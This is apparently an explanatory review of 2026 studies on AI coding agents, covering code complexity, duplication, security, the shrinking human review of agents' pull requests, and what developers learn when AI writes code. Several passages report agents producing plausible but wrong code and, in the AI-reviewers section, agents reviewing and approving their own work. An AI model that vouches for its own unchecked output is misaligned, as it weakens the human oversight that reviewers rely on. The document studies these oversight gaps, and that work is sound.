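
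Where an agent was the first AI tool, the gain in speed lasted longer. The number of lines added more than tripled in the first month and was still well above the expected level six months later. Code complexity also rose, from 21% above the expected level in the first month to 49% above it by the fifth.

Projects that already used an AI editor gained little from adding an agent. Their commits rose for about three months, then fell to an estimated 35% below the expected level by the sixth month. Code complexity was higher throughout, but it was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused that earlier increase, so the 43% figure for complexity probably overstates its effect.

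Much of the increase in warnings came from projects having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for a project's size and recent activity, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. By this measure, the code was no worse, but projects had more of it to maintain.

After accounting for size, projects using Cursor were still about 9% more complex than comparable projects. He et al. conclude that the AI's code was inherently more complicated than code written by people. They also note that the complexity measure was designed for human code and may not show how hard AI code is to work with.

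### How complexity slows later work

Suppose an agent adds working rules for bonuses, part-time staff and unpaid leave to a payroll program, all as conditions inside one long function. Then the tax law changes, and a developer has to find out which employees it affects. Three yes-or-no conditions can produce eight cases, and six can produce 64. As conditions are added, she and her reviewer have more cases to understand before she can safely change the function.

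He and colleagues tested for this effect by checking whether projects slowed down after their complexity rose. Their estimates imply that, other things being equal, a project added about 0.7% fewer lines of code in the month after a 1% increase in complexity. At that rate, the 42% increase in complexity after projects adopted Cursor would reduce the lines they added by about 22%.

That is a substantial effect, but too small to explain why the whole gain in speed disappeared. The researchers calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out the gain. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated when it struggled with harder work, and stopped using it. Consistent with this, projects still added code faster in months when developers were updating their Cursor settings. But developers may also update their settings more when they're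 busy anyway.

Lines added are also a poor measure of speed at this stage. A developer who spends a month simplifying the payroll function may remove more lines than she adds, yet help her team work faster.

The slowdown may be smaller in companies. Volunteers on open-source projects can drop a tool whenever they like and may have little time for review or testing. Companies often require both, which could catch needlessly complicated code before it is added to the product. These requirements could also lead companies to keep using a tool that their developers find frustrating.

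### Writing code that already exists

Duplicated code causes a related problem. If the payroll program has two functions that round salaries, a developer may correct one and never find the other. Before-and-after studies found no clear increase in duplicated lines on average, but SonarQube mainly detects long stretches of matching code, so it can miss two functions that do the same job but are written differently.

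Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project. A model turned every function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. The researchers compared each new function with all the functions already in the project, leaving out those that a developer had only moved or renamed. Each pull request received the score of its closest match:

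redundancy = the highest value of cos(v(f), v(g)) over all new functions f and existing functions g

Here v(f) and v(g) are the vectors, and the cosine is close to 1 when they are very similar. The average score for agents' pull requests was 0.287, which is 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people's. The score depends only on the most similar pair of functions in each pull request, and a high value suggests duplication without proving it, so the result doesn't mean that agents duplicated 87% more code.

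The study's conventional measures showed little difference between agents and people. Across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, files changed by agents gained an average of 23.8 lines of code, compared with 23.0 for people. About 85% of file changes had no measurable complexity. But people removed more code, 25.5 lines per file compared with 16.6 for agents. This fits the idea that agents tend to add new code where a person might rework existing code.

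Reviewers did not seem to mind the repetition in agents' code. A program that classifies emotions detected less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than in comments on people's, and more neutral and joyful language, though also more sadness. The researchers infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. But tone is weak evidence of how carefully reviewers read the code. They may have noticed the repetition and asked politely for a change, or felt no reason to be angry with a machine.

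The redundancy result comes from one project, chosen because it had the most pull requests in the data. Agents may duplicate less code in a smaller project, where existing functions are easier to find.

### Whether instruction files help

Many teams now keep instructions for agents alongside their code, in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. These files might describe the project's conventions and structure, or list checks for the agent to run before it finishes. A line such as "use the existing rounding function for all salaries" could prevent the duplicate in the payroll program.

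Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, examined whether projects with such files had fewer problems. They used the data from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* and divided the projects by whether they had any instructions or settings for AI tools in November 2025. The table covers projects whose first AI tool was an agent.

| Change after agents arrived | No files | Files |
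|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with files as in those without, even though the projects with files added more code. The files made no real difference to duplicated lines, which rose significantly in both groups. There was no significant rise in the original analysis of these projects, so it's unclear whether agents increase this simpler kind of copying.

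Something other than the files may have kept complexity down. Only 3.8% of these projects with files added their first one before the month they started using the agent. In most of them, the agent was already in use when somebody wrote the instructions, so the average effect includes code that the instructions may not have influenced.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider several other explanations. Teams that write instructions may also review and test more carefully, use more capable models, or use agents differently. Projects with instruction files were also more popular and active before they adopted agents, and their practices may have differed in ways the data don't record. But some teams may have written instructions because their code was getting worse, which would make the files look less useful than they are.

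Chance could also account for much of the gap, because the complexity estimates are imprecise. The two groups' estimates differ by about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually look for a difference of about two. The 1.3 figure, calculated from the published standard errors, is approximate because both groups used the same comparison projects.

A randomized trial could settle the matter by giving instruction files to some projects and not to others before they start using agents. Researchers could also vary the files' contents, since this study counted an empty template and a carefully written guide in the same way. In a separate sample of company projects, 74% of the files never changed after being added, so many may describe conventions the team has since abandoned.

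A team doesn't need to settle the causal question before writing instructions, because a few pages take little effort and even a modest benefit would justify it. But complexity still rose by 27% in projects that had instructions, so they don't replace reviewing the code and simplifying it from time to time.

### Security and failures in use

Security flaws are harder to find than ordinary bugs because the software can work perfectly for everyone who uses it as intended. An agent might write a payroll export that gives each manager the right file but never checks which company the manager works for. A test in which a manager requests their own company's file would pass, and to catch the flaw, somebody would have to think of requesting another company's file.

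Researchers have shown that language models can write code with known kinds of vulnerability, but it is less clear whether developers who use AI end up with less secure software. He et al. describe the results of earlier controlled experiments as mixed, and Denisov-Blanch et al. cite a 2023 study of Copilot as evidence that AI help doesn't significantly increase vulnerabilities. Those studies concerned autocomplete and chat tools, so their results may not apply to agents, which can change dozens of files before anyone reviews the changes.

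The before-and-after studies cover agents but don't measure security separately. SonarQube's warnings include possible security flaws, but the researchers counted them together with reliability and maintainability problems. The 30% increase in warnings after adopting Cursor could therefore include many new security flaws or almost none.

FrontierCode 2.0's tasks include security fixes, but its overall score doesn't separate them from other work. It also tests whether an agent that is told about a bug in one part of a program fixes the same bug in a neighboring part. This thoroughness is especially important for security, because an attacker can exploit the bug if it remains in either part.

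People also write flawed code. In 80% of its tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the version the project merged, and the company's checks often found unusual cases that the merged code handled wrongly. During the checks, an AI agent found a vulnerability in code a project had already merged, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Agents can therefore improve security by inspecting code, even if they also introduce flaws when they write it.

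Evidence on failures in running software is indirect. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, the amount of code rose significantly but bug reports per developer did not. If reports really stayed level, there were fewer of them per line of code. That might mean agents' code was at least as reliable as people's, or that much of the new code was wordy, rarely used or low in risk. Counting bug reports also gives a misspelled label the same weight as a missed salary payment. To compare agents with people directly, researchers would have to trace each failure to the change that caused it, record who or what wrote it, and compare it with changes of similar size and importance.

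## How closely people review code written by agents

To review a change well, a reviewer must work out what it is meant to do, trace what it does, test it, and judge whether it suits the project. For the payroll fix, she reads the issue and learns that the export leaves out the last employee. She follows the changed lines to see where the program now ends the list, and checks which other reports rely on the same code. She runs the export with five employees and then with none. Finally, she considers whether the fix follows the team's conventions and whether the next developer could easily change it.

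A reviewer can take some shortcuts when a colleague wrote the code. She may know that he has maintained that part of the code for years, and she can ask him why he moved a particular line. Tidy code and a clear description also used to suggest that the author had taken care. An agent produces both even when its change is wrong. The reviewer can ask the agent for its reasons, but then she has to check those too. The developer who assigned the task knows what they asked for, but may not know why the agent solved it this way.

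*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, 63% of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. One question was what makes these harder to approve than pull requests written by people, a wording that invites complaints. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 described them as harder. Their most common reason (41%) was that AI code missed the project's context or unwritten rules. About 30% mentioned each of three other problems: code that looked right but was wrong, unclear intent, and the lack of a person who could answer for the change.

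### Reviews that leave a record

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects and found that about 61% had no recorded review. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset that several other studies of review also use. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. (The paper gives 40.34% for the last group, but its count of 4,034 is 31% of the total.) Only 16% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded review involving a person.

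People probably read more than these figures suggest. If a maintainer reads a change and merges it without a word, Duma and colleagues count that pull request as unreviewed. People's own pull requests often get little visible attention too, as a comparison within the same projects shows:

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person visibly took part | 30% | 31% |
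| Reviewed only by AI (share of those reviewed) | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of those reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that gave an AI tool instructions | 26% | 2% |

People took part in reviewing almost the same share of agents' work as of other people's work, but they did different things in those reviews. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work told an AI tool what to do, such as fix a formatting error. A reviewer might write such a comment after reading the code closely, or after noticing that an automated check had failed. The other comments don't clearly show careful review either, because Duma and colleagues count remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as ordinary human review.

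A few very active accounts can distort average review rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without visible AI use received a review, and the rate for those with visible AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower. When the researchers weighted the results by contributor, the gap disappeared. Accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk had a review rate below 30%. The main problem may therefore be bulk submission rather than AI use by ordinary contributors.

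Review of agents' work has also become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for people's pull requests.

That recovery looks less complete when we consider who reviewed the code. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the task to the agent. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible. The developer did not write the code and may be reading it for the first time, but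 they chose the task, want it finished, and may share any misunderstanding that went into the instructions.

### More rounds and fewer questions

Reviewers' comments are better evidence of their engagement than the fact that a review took place. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed a person's. But a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments asked about the purpose or design of the code (for example, "why are we removing this?"), at 17% for agents' code and 31% for people's.

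Conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, but this doesn't show that reviewers were more engaged. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about a fifth of a comment. The count also includes the agents' replies, which make a conversation longer without any extra effort from the reviewer. Agents replied in about two-thirds of the conversations about their code.

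Reviewers also spend some of the additional rounds managing the agent. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer was paying attention, but much of the conversation wasn't about whether the code was correct.

The fall in questions is more worrying, because asking about a change is one of the main ways a reviewer comes to understand it. About 43% of opening comments on people's code contained some kind of question, compared with 23% on agents' code (both figures are sums of the researchers' categories). Reviewers of agents' code were more likely to suggest a change without asking anything or naming a weakness (33% compared with 12%). They seem to have been more inclined to instruct the agent than to consult it as the code's author.

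Reviewers may have sought fewer explanations of agents' code because agents handled simpler changes or described them more fully, or because reviewers saw little point in asking an agent to explain its choices. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and Zhong and colleagues did not compare the same reviewers on matched changes. The results are modest evidence that people reviewing agents' code try less often to find out why it was written that way.

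### Whether agents make reviewers complacent

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully once it has been right most of the time. A reviewer who has approved 50 good changes from an agent may skim the next one. If agents have this effect, oversight will weaken most for the kinds of changes that agents have usually gotten right.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests in the AIDev data, over about seven months in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The agents' changes had not become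 smaller.

In the same projects, the approval rate for people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had probably got used to approving agents' work and were inspecting it less.

The agents may also have improved, since all four main ones received updates during the period. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues take the fact that reviewers who approved more also commented less as a sign of reduced effort. But an approval generally needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so the two trends would occur together even if people read as closely as before. Reviews also came later, 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, though the extra time could be waiting rather than reading.

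*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on what causes these changes. It followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in projects where agents weren't active. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as the complacency theory predicts, but they changed in the same way in the projects without agents. Awan concludes that the change reflects a wider trend in software development rather than the adoption of agents.

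Other changes were specific to projects with agents. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and testing improved on all three of Awan's measures, while developers' coding effort stayed about the same. The improvement in testing suggests that developers weren't becoming generally careless. But an agent or chat assistant can write both descriptions and tests, so these improvements don't show how well anyone understood the code.

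Awan's results count heavily against the claim that agents make reviewers complacent. They do support the idea that review has become looser, but they suggest that agents aren't the reason.

Yu and colleagues' comparison with people's pull requests doesn't rule out a wider trend. It covers only projects that had agents, and it mostly compares groups of reviewers month by month. Only 26 reviewers had enough data to track how they treated agents' code over time. Yu and colleagues also found that people's code became harder to get approved, whereas Awan found that reviews became more permissive even where there were no agents. Both studies used AIDev, so their findings probably differ because they chose different developers and measures.

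Awan's design is better suited to finding the cause, and the data give no good reason to think that agents make a project's reviewers laxer than reviewers elsewhere. The data don't show whether AI in general has made review looser, because developers in the comparison projects may have used AI privately, and AI may have contributed to the wider trend by increasing the amount of code everywhere. Whatever the cause, agents are now adding a great deal of code while reviews have become less detailed.

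None of these studies measured the share of faults that reviewers catch, which complacency would reduce. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, comes closer. In it, 385 developers reviewed proposed code revisions, some of them incorrect, each labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on which revisions they accepted, but they accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was more complex. If this holds in ordinary work, the complexity that agents add to a project could weaken review even among people who distrust AI.

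### Volume, fatigue and polish

The most obvious pressure on reviewers is the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that gave its engineers AI tools without usage limits. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer. The company had almost reached that goal by April 2026, when it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

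By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. AI tools reviewed more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, extra code led to longer reviews, but this company seems to have handled at least part of its extra code by examining each change less.

The share of changes that developers later undid or had to fix stayed flat. This is some evidence that the lighter reviews did no harm, at least in the short run. Engineers may have learned which changes needed attention, and the AI reviewers may have caught what people missed. But like bug reports, these measures leave out faults that nobody has noticed, and they don't measure whether anyone at the company still understands the code.

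Agarwal and colleagues collected what practitioners have written about code review to find out what might explain such trends. They used a language model to sort the claims in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then used the results to map how one factor might affect another.

In this account, more code leads to shallower reviews because reviewers have less time for each change and because they get tired and lose interest. One writer says "they're skimming, not reading", and another developer reports being "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code". Companies can move people from coding to reviewing, but many developers enjoy reviewing less than coding, and agents may produce enough code to fill the extra hours.

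Polished code makes the problem worse, because reviewers may take clean, conventional code as a sign that it works. This would fit the mild reactions to agents' redundant code in the crewAI project. Polish can also make people who have learned to distrust it read more closely. Some writers describe reading every line of an agent's code as if it came from a confident but only moderately competent junior developer. They expect this to take longer but to reveal more faults.

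Agarwal and colleagues also describe a vicious circle. A reviewer who skims the payroll change learns less about the payroll program, so she is less able to judge the next change and more likely to skim it too. This theory is plausible, but the researchers built it from opinions and haven't yet tested the links. The people who write about code review include vendors and enthusiasts, and AI may have written some of the documents.

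### What reviewers say they need

When asked directly, reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written pull requests. Rahman and colleagues asked the same respondents matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. The answers in the last row come from a second paper on the survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

| Reviewers who... | People's code | AI's code |
|---|---|---|
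| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they can't settle a remaining doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
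| Would probably accept a refactoring that passes its tests, with no further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

(A refactoring reorganizes code without changing what the program does.)

Reviewers said they run or inspect tests more often for AI code, but are less willing to approve it based on those tests. These answers are compatible because an agent can make the same mistake in both the code and the test. Suppose it wrongly leaves contractors out of a payroll export. It may also leave them out of the test, and both will look fine. Running the test is still useful, but the reviewer has to think of the contractors herself.

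These strict standards contrast with the silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied. People may describe how they would like to review, then approve quickly when 20 changes are waiting. The survey may also have exaggerated the difference, because its questions about accepting changes without explanation always put the AI version after the version about people, which could have encouraged contrasting answers. The two studies also cover different people, so some reviewers may really have become stricter while others became more relaxed.

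Respondents also chose what they would most like to receive with a pull request. The most popular choice for both AI-written and human-written code was a clear statement of the change's purpose and limits. For AI code, 35.6% wanted a summary of what the AI wrote and what a person edited, compared with 11.7% for human code. Another 33.9% wanted somebody to state that they could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human code. About 13% wanted a named maintenance owner for each kind of code. Reviewers apparently want someone who understands the change, which naming an owner doesn't guarantee.

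### Rules for contributors

Hora and Robbes, as summarized by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Disclosing that an agent wrote the code takes little effort and helps a reviewer see where to look harder. But it doesn't show whether anybody has checked the code, and contributors who expect a cold reception have a reason not to disclose. It would be more useful if the developer of the payroll fix said that the agent wrote the change and its test, that the developer ran the export on last month's data, and that nobody has tried it with an empty list, so the reviewer could start with that case.

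Limits on submissions protect reviewers' time more directly. Respondents suggested capping how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open, asking people to discuss an issue before sending code, and splitting large changes into stages. Many already screen what they receive. Two-thirds said they wanted automated tests to pass before they reviewed AI code, and 65% said they would put off or skip a pull request with a vague, AI-generated description.

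Such limits can shut out newcomers, who have no track record. In another study that Rahman and colleagues summarize, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors to open-source projects was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If a newcomer's AI submission seemed careless, 56% of reviewers in the survey would ask the contributor to show that they understood it before starting a review, while 13% would close work that looked like unedited AI output.

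The evidence attached to a change can also depend on the change's risks. Respondents wanted a trial run and a plan for undoing the change when an agent alters a database, measurements when its change is supposed to make a program faster, and a specialist's approval when it changes how passwords or permissions are handled. For the payroll program, a developer could attach a comparison of every employee's pay before and after the change. A reviewer can check that in minutes, and it would reveal many errors that are hard to see in the code. The comparison is reliable only if someone other than the agent has confirmed that it covers the right cases.

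Yu and colleagues suggest ways to keep reviewers from approving changes out of habit, such as rotating reviewers and having a second person check some of the changes when one reviewer has approved many in a row. These measures would take little effort and would make sense even if Awan is right that agents aren't the reason for looser review. None of these studies tested whether any of the measures helps reviewers catch more faults.

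### AI reviewers

AI tools can read every change within minutes and already do a large share of code review. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That would be a real improvement, since those bugs got past the checks in place at the time, but somebody else would still have had to find the other two-thirds. The estimate covers only known bugs, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which take up the time that AI review is meant to save.

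Developers ignore or reject most of what AI reviewers suggest. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. The AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so each group contributed roughly 14,500 adopted changes. But developers also had to read or skip more than 70,000 AI suggestions that they didn't use. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human suggestions did.

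AI reviewers also do only part of a reviewer's job. More than 95% of their comments were about defects or improvements to the code, and they rarely asked what a change was for or explained how the project worked. About 86% of the conversations they started ended after the first comment. A team that relies on AI reviewers may catch more mistakes, but its members may learn less from one another.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an AI reviewed an agent's code, the agent was reviewing its own work. If that agent has misunderstood who belongs in the payroll export, it may well approve its own mistake. A different model, or the same model given the original issue and told to look for missing cases, should have a better chance of catching the mistake, though the study didn't test this.

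*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that automatically reviews only changes that meet conservative safety criteria. The criteria differ according to whether a person, an AI or a conventional program made the change. Meta had a strong reason to build RADAR, because some of its large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. This frees people to review riskier changes, provided the system can reliably identify them.

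### Whether a person must understand every change

Developers disagree about whether a person still needs to understand everything that goes into a product. Monperrus would hand all review over to agents. Others insist that somebody must understand each change before it is merged. One writer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues says, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." Many practitioners take a position in between and would keep human approval for important changes but leave routine ones to automated checks.

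Part of the disagreement is about what review is for. Besides finding faults, a reviewer learns how the system works, which helps her repair it later or notice that a new request conflicts with an old rule. If only finding faults matters, whoever finds more of them should do the review, and better AI reviewers could settle the disagreement. But an AI that caught every bug would not teach the team how the system works. Supporters of full automation can answer that agents will do the repairs too. That answer is strongest for software that is easy to test and restore, and weakest in an emergency that the agents have caused or failed to fix.

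A company can make someone responsible for code they haven't read, much as a manager answers for the work of a department. This gives the person a reason to insist on good tests and safeguards, but it doesn't enable them to explain a failure, such as why payroll code paid an employee the wrong salary. If one engineer approves 50 changes a day without reading them, customers may wrongly believe that a person has checked the work.

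When a team merges an agent's change without reading it, there may be nobody who knows how it works. Those who would relax the rule can point out that teams never fully understood the code they merged. In the projects where Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests, 35% of people's had no recorded review either. But whoever wrote those changes usually knew how they worked.

Sorting changes by risk is the most practical compromise, but it depends on judging the risk correctly. A one-line change to how a payroll program rounds numbers looks trivial but could alter everybody's pay. Reviewers who check only the purpose and overall design can miss such a line even when they are attentive. Agarwal and colleagues also expect reviewers who work this way to gradually lose their understanding of the code.

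A rule that someone must understand every line would be very hard to follow at a company where each reviewer's load has doubled. The case for the rule is much stronger when a failure would be hard to notice or undo. A test and an AI review are probably enough if an agent corrects a column heading in the payroll export. But if it changes the code that stops one company from downloading another's salary data, a person should be able to explain how the new check works before anyone merges it.

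## What developers understand and learn when AI writes the code

A developer may be able to explain one change without knowing the program around it, or may know the program well but be unable to repair its code without help. AI can affect each of these abilities differently.

A developer who can explain a fix to a payroll export understands that piece of code. She understands the system if she also knows which reports use the export and why the team decided to round each salary before adding them up. Her skill is her ability to write code and find faults in it unaided, which she can also use on other programs.

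Several experiments have found that people understand code less well when an AI has just written it for them. The evidence about their understanding of whole systems is mainly theory and anecdotes. No one yet knows whether experienced developers lose their skills over months or years of AI use.

### A program as a theory

In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programming is a form of theory building. Storey (2026) explains in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that the theory is the set of mental models people use to reason about how a system works and how to change it. Naur thought this theory exists mainly in the programmers' heads rather than in the code.

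Suppose a payroll program sends payments to the bank a day early because the bank once rejected a late batch. The code contains the instruction but not the reason for it. A developer who doesn't know the reason may mistake the extra day for an error and remove it when she rewrites the schedule, and every test may still pass.

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies Naur's argument to coding agents. The model doesn't learn the theory as it works, so the programmer has to build and remember it. In each session, an instruction file can give the agent only the part of the theory that somebody has written down.

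Cognitive debt is the recent name for losing this understanding, or never building it. It extends technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work later caused by releasing immature code quickly. Researchers still use the newer term in different ways. Storey uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, apply it to one person who doesn't understand a system well enough for a particular task. By their definition, a developer who is only correcting a column heading may have no debt, while one changing the tax calculation in the same program may have a lot.

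Storey saw an example of such a loss in a university course where student teams built software products. By week eight, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They also hadn't written down their reasons, a separate problem that Storey calls intent debt.

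This illustrates Naur's point but can't establish that AI caused the trouble, since student teams got stuck before AI and this team's code may also have been messy. The warning signs Storey lists are also ambiguous, because they all occur in old systems that people wrote by hand: developers avoid changing parts of the system, changes have unexpected effects, newcomers take a long time to learn the program, or only one person understands it.

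Practitioners report similar problems. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources and found accounts of harder maintenance, weaker expertise and less shared knowledge. Such accounts can't measure understanding over time, and the researchers call for studies that do. Vendor-funded surveys are even weaker evidence. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports a "comprehension gap" found in a survey for Undo, which sells AI tools for tracing the causes of software failures. Undo benefits if companies believe they have this problem, and a survey of opinions can't measure what developers understand.

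### A trial with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is a randomized trial of what developers learn when they use AI for an unfamiliar task. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, and the main result runs against the company's commercial interest.

The 52 participants used Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a Python program do several things at once, such as keeping a clock running while it waits for data. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Both groups could search the web.

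After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. The researchers asked them to work as fast as they could, but also told them that a quiz would follow. Everyone took the quiz without AI, answering 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on the concepts they had just used.

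The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.01).

The group without AI scored an average of 0.738 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d). A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time.

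The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Fixing some of these errors taught people about Trio. For example, programmers have to mark where the program waits for a function to finish, and they get a warning if they forget. Someone who works out what the warning means has learned a rule that the quiz tested. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately.

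AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions to the AI. The trial may understate the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users were significantly faster, partly because some of the others struggled with ordinary Python. The researchers then added Python hints to the main trial so that it would measure learning about the Trio library.

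Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of them had been coding for at least seven years. Participants who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The result therefore applies to people new to a library, including some who have programmed for years.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and described six patterns of use, which cover 24 of the 26 people with AI.

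| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Had AI find faults or check the code, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Code first, questions later | Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
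| Code with explanations | Asked for both together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Concepts only | Asked how Trio works and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who delegated everything to AI finished fastest and learned little. Two others worked in nearly the same way, but asked about the code after AI wrote it. They took a few minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors, resolved them on their own, and scored about the same as people without AI.

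These comparisons can't show that one way of using AI causes better learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks follow-up questions may already be more curious or know more about the subject. People who repeatedly asked AI to fix their code may have done so because they didn't understand Trio, which would partly explain their low scores. The groups are also so small that one different score could change the 86% considerably. To find out whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to do it.

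People who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same. Shen and Tamkin suggest that mental effort matters more for learning than time spent typing.

Some participants regretted how they had worked. One felt "lazy" for not reading the introduction to Trio closely, and another said the time limit had left less time than usual to build a mental model. All of them received the same fee however much they learned, and none had to maintain the program afterwards. A developer who expected to use Trio for years would have more reason to study it, but might also have a manager pressing them to finish.

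Nobody in the trial had used the library, Trio, before. A developer who already knows Trio gives up less learning by letting AI write routine code. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work that uses existing skills but make new ones harder to learn.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a randomized experiment with 54 computer science students.

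The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files and summarized what it had done. The other used a restricted chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students didn't know that they would then have to answer 12 questions about their own code. They had to recognize pieces of it, explain what a piece was for, or predict what would happen to the game if it changed.

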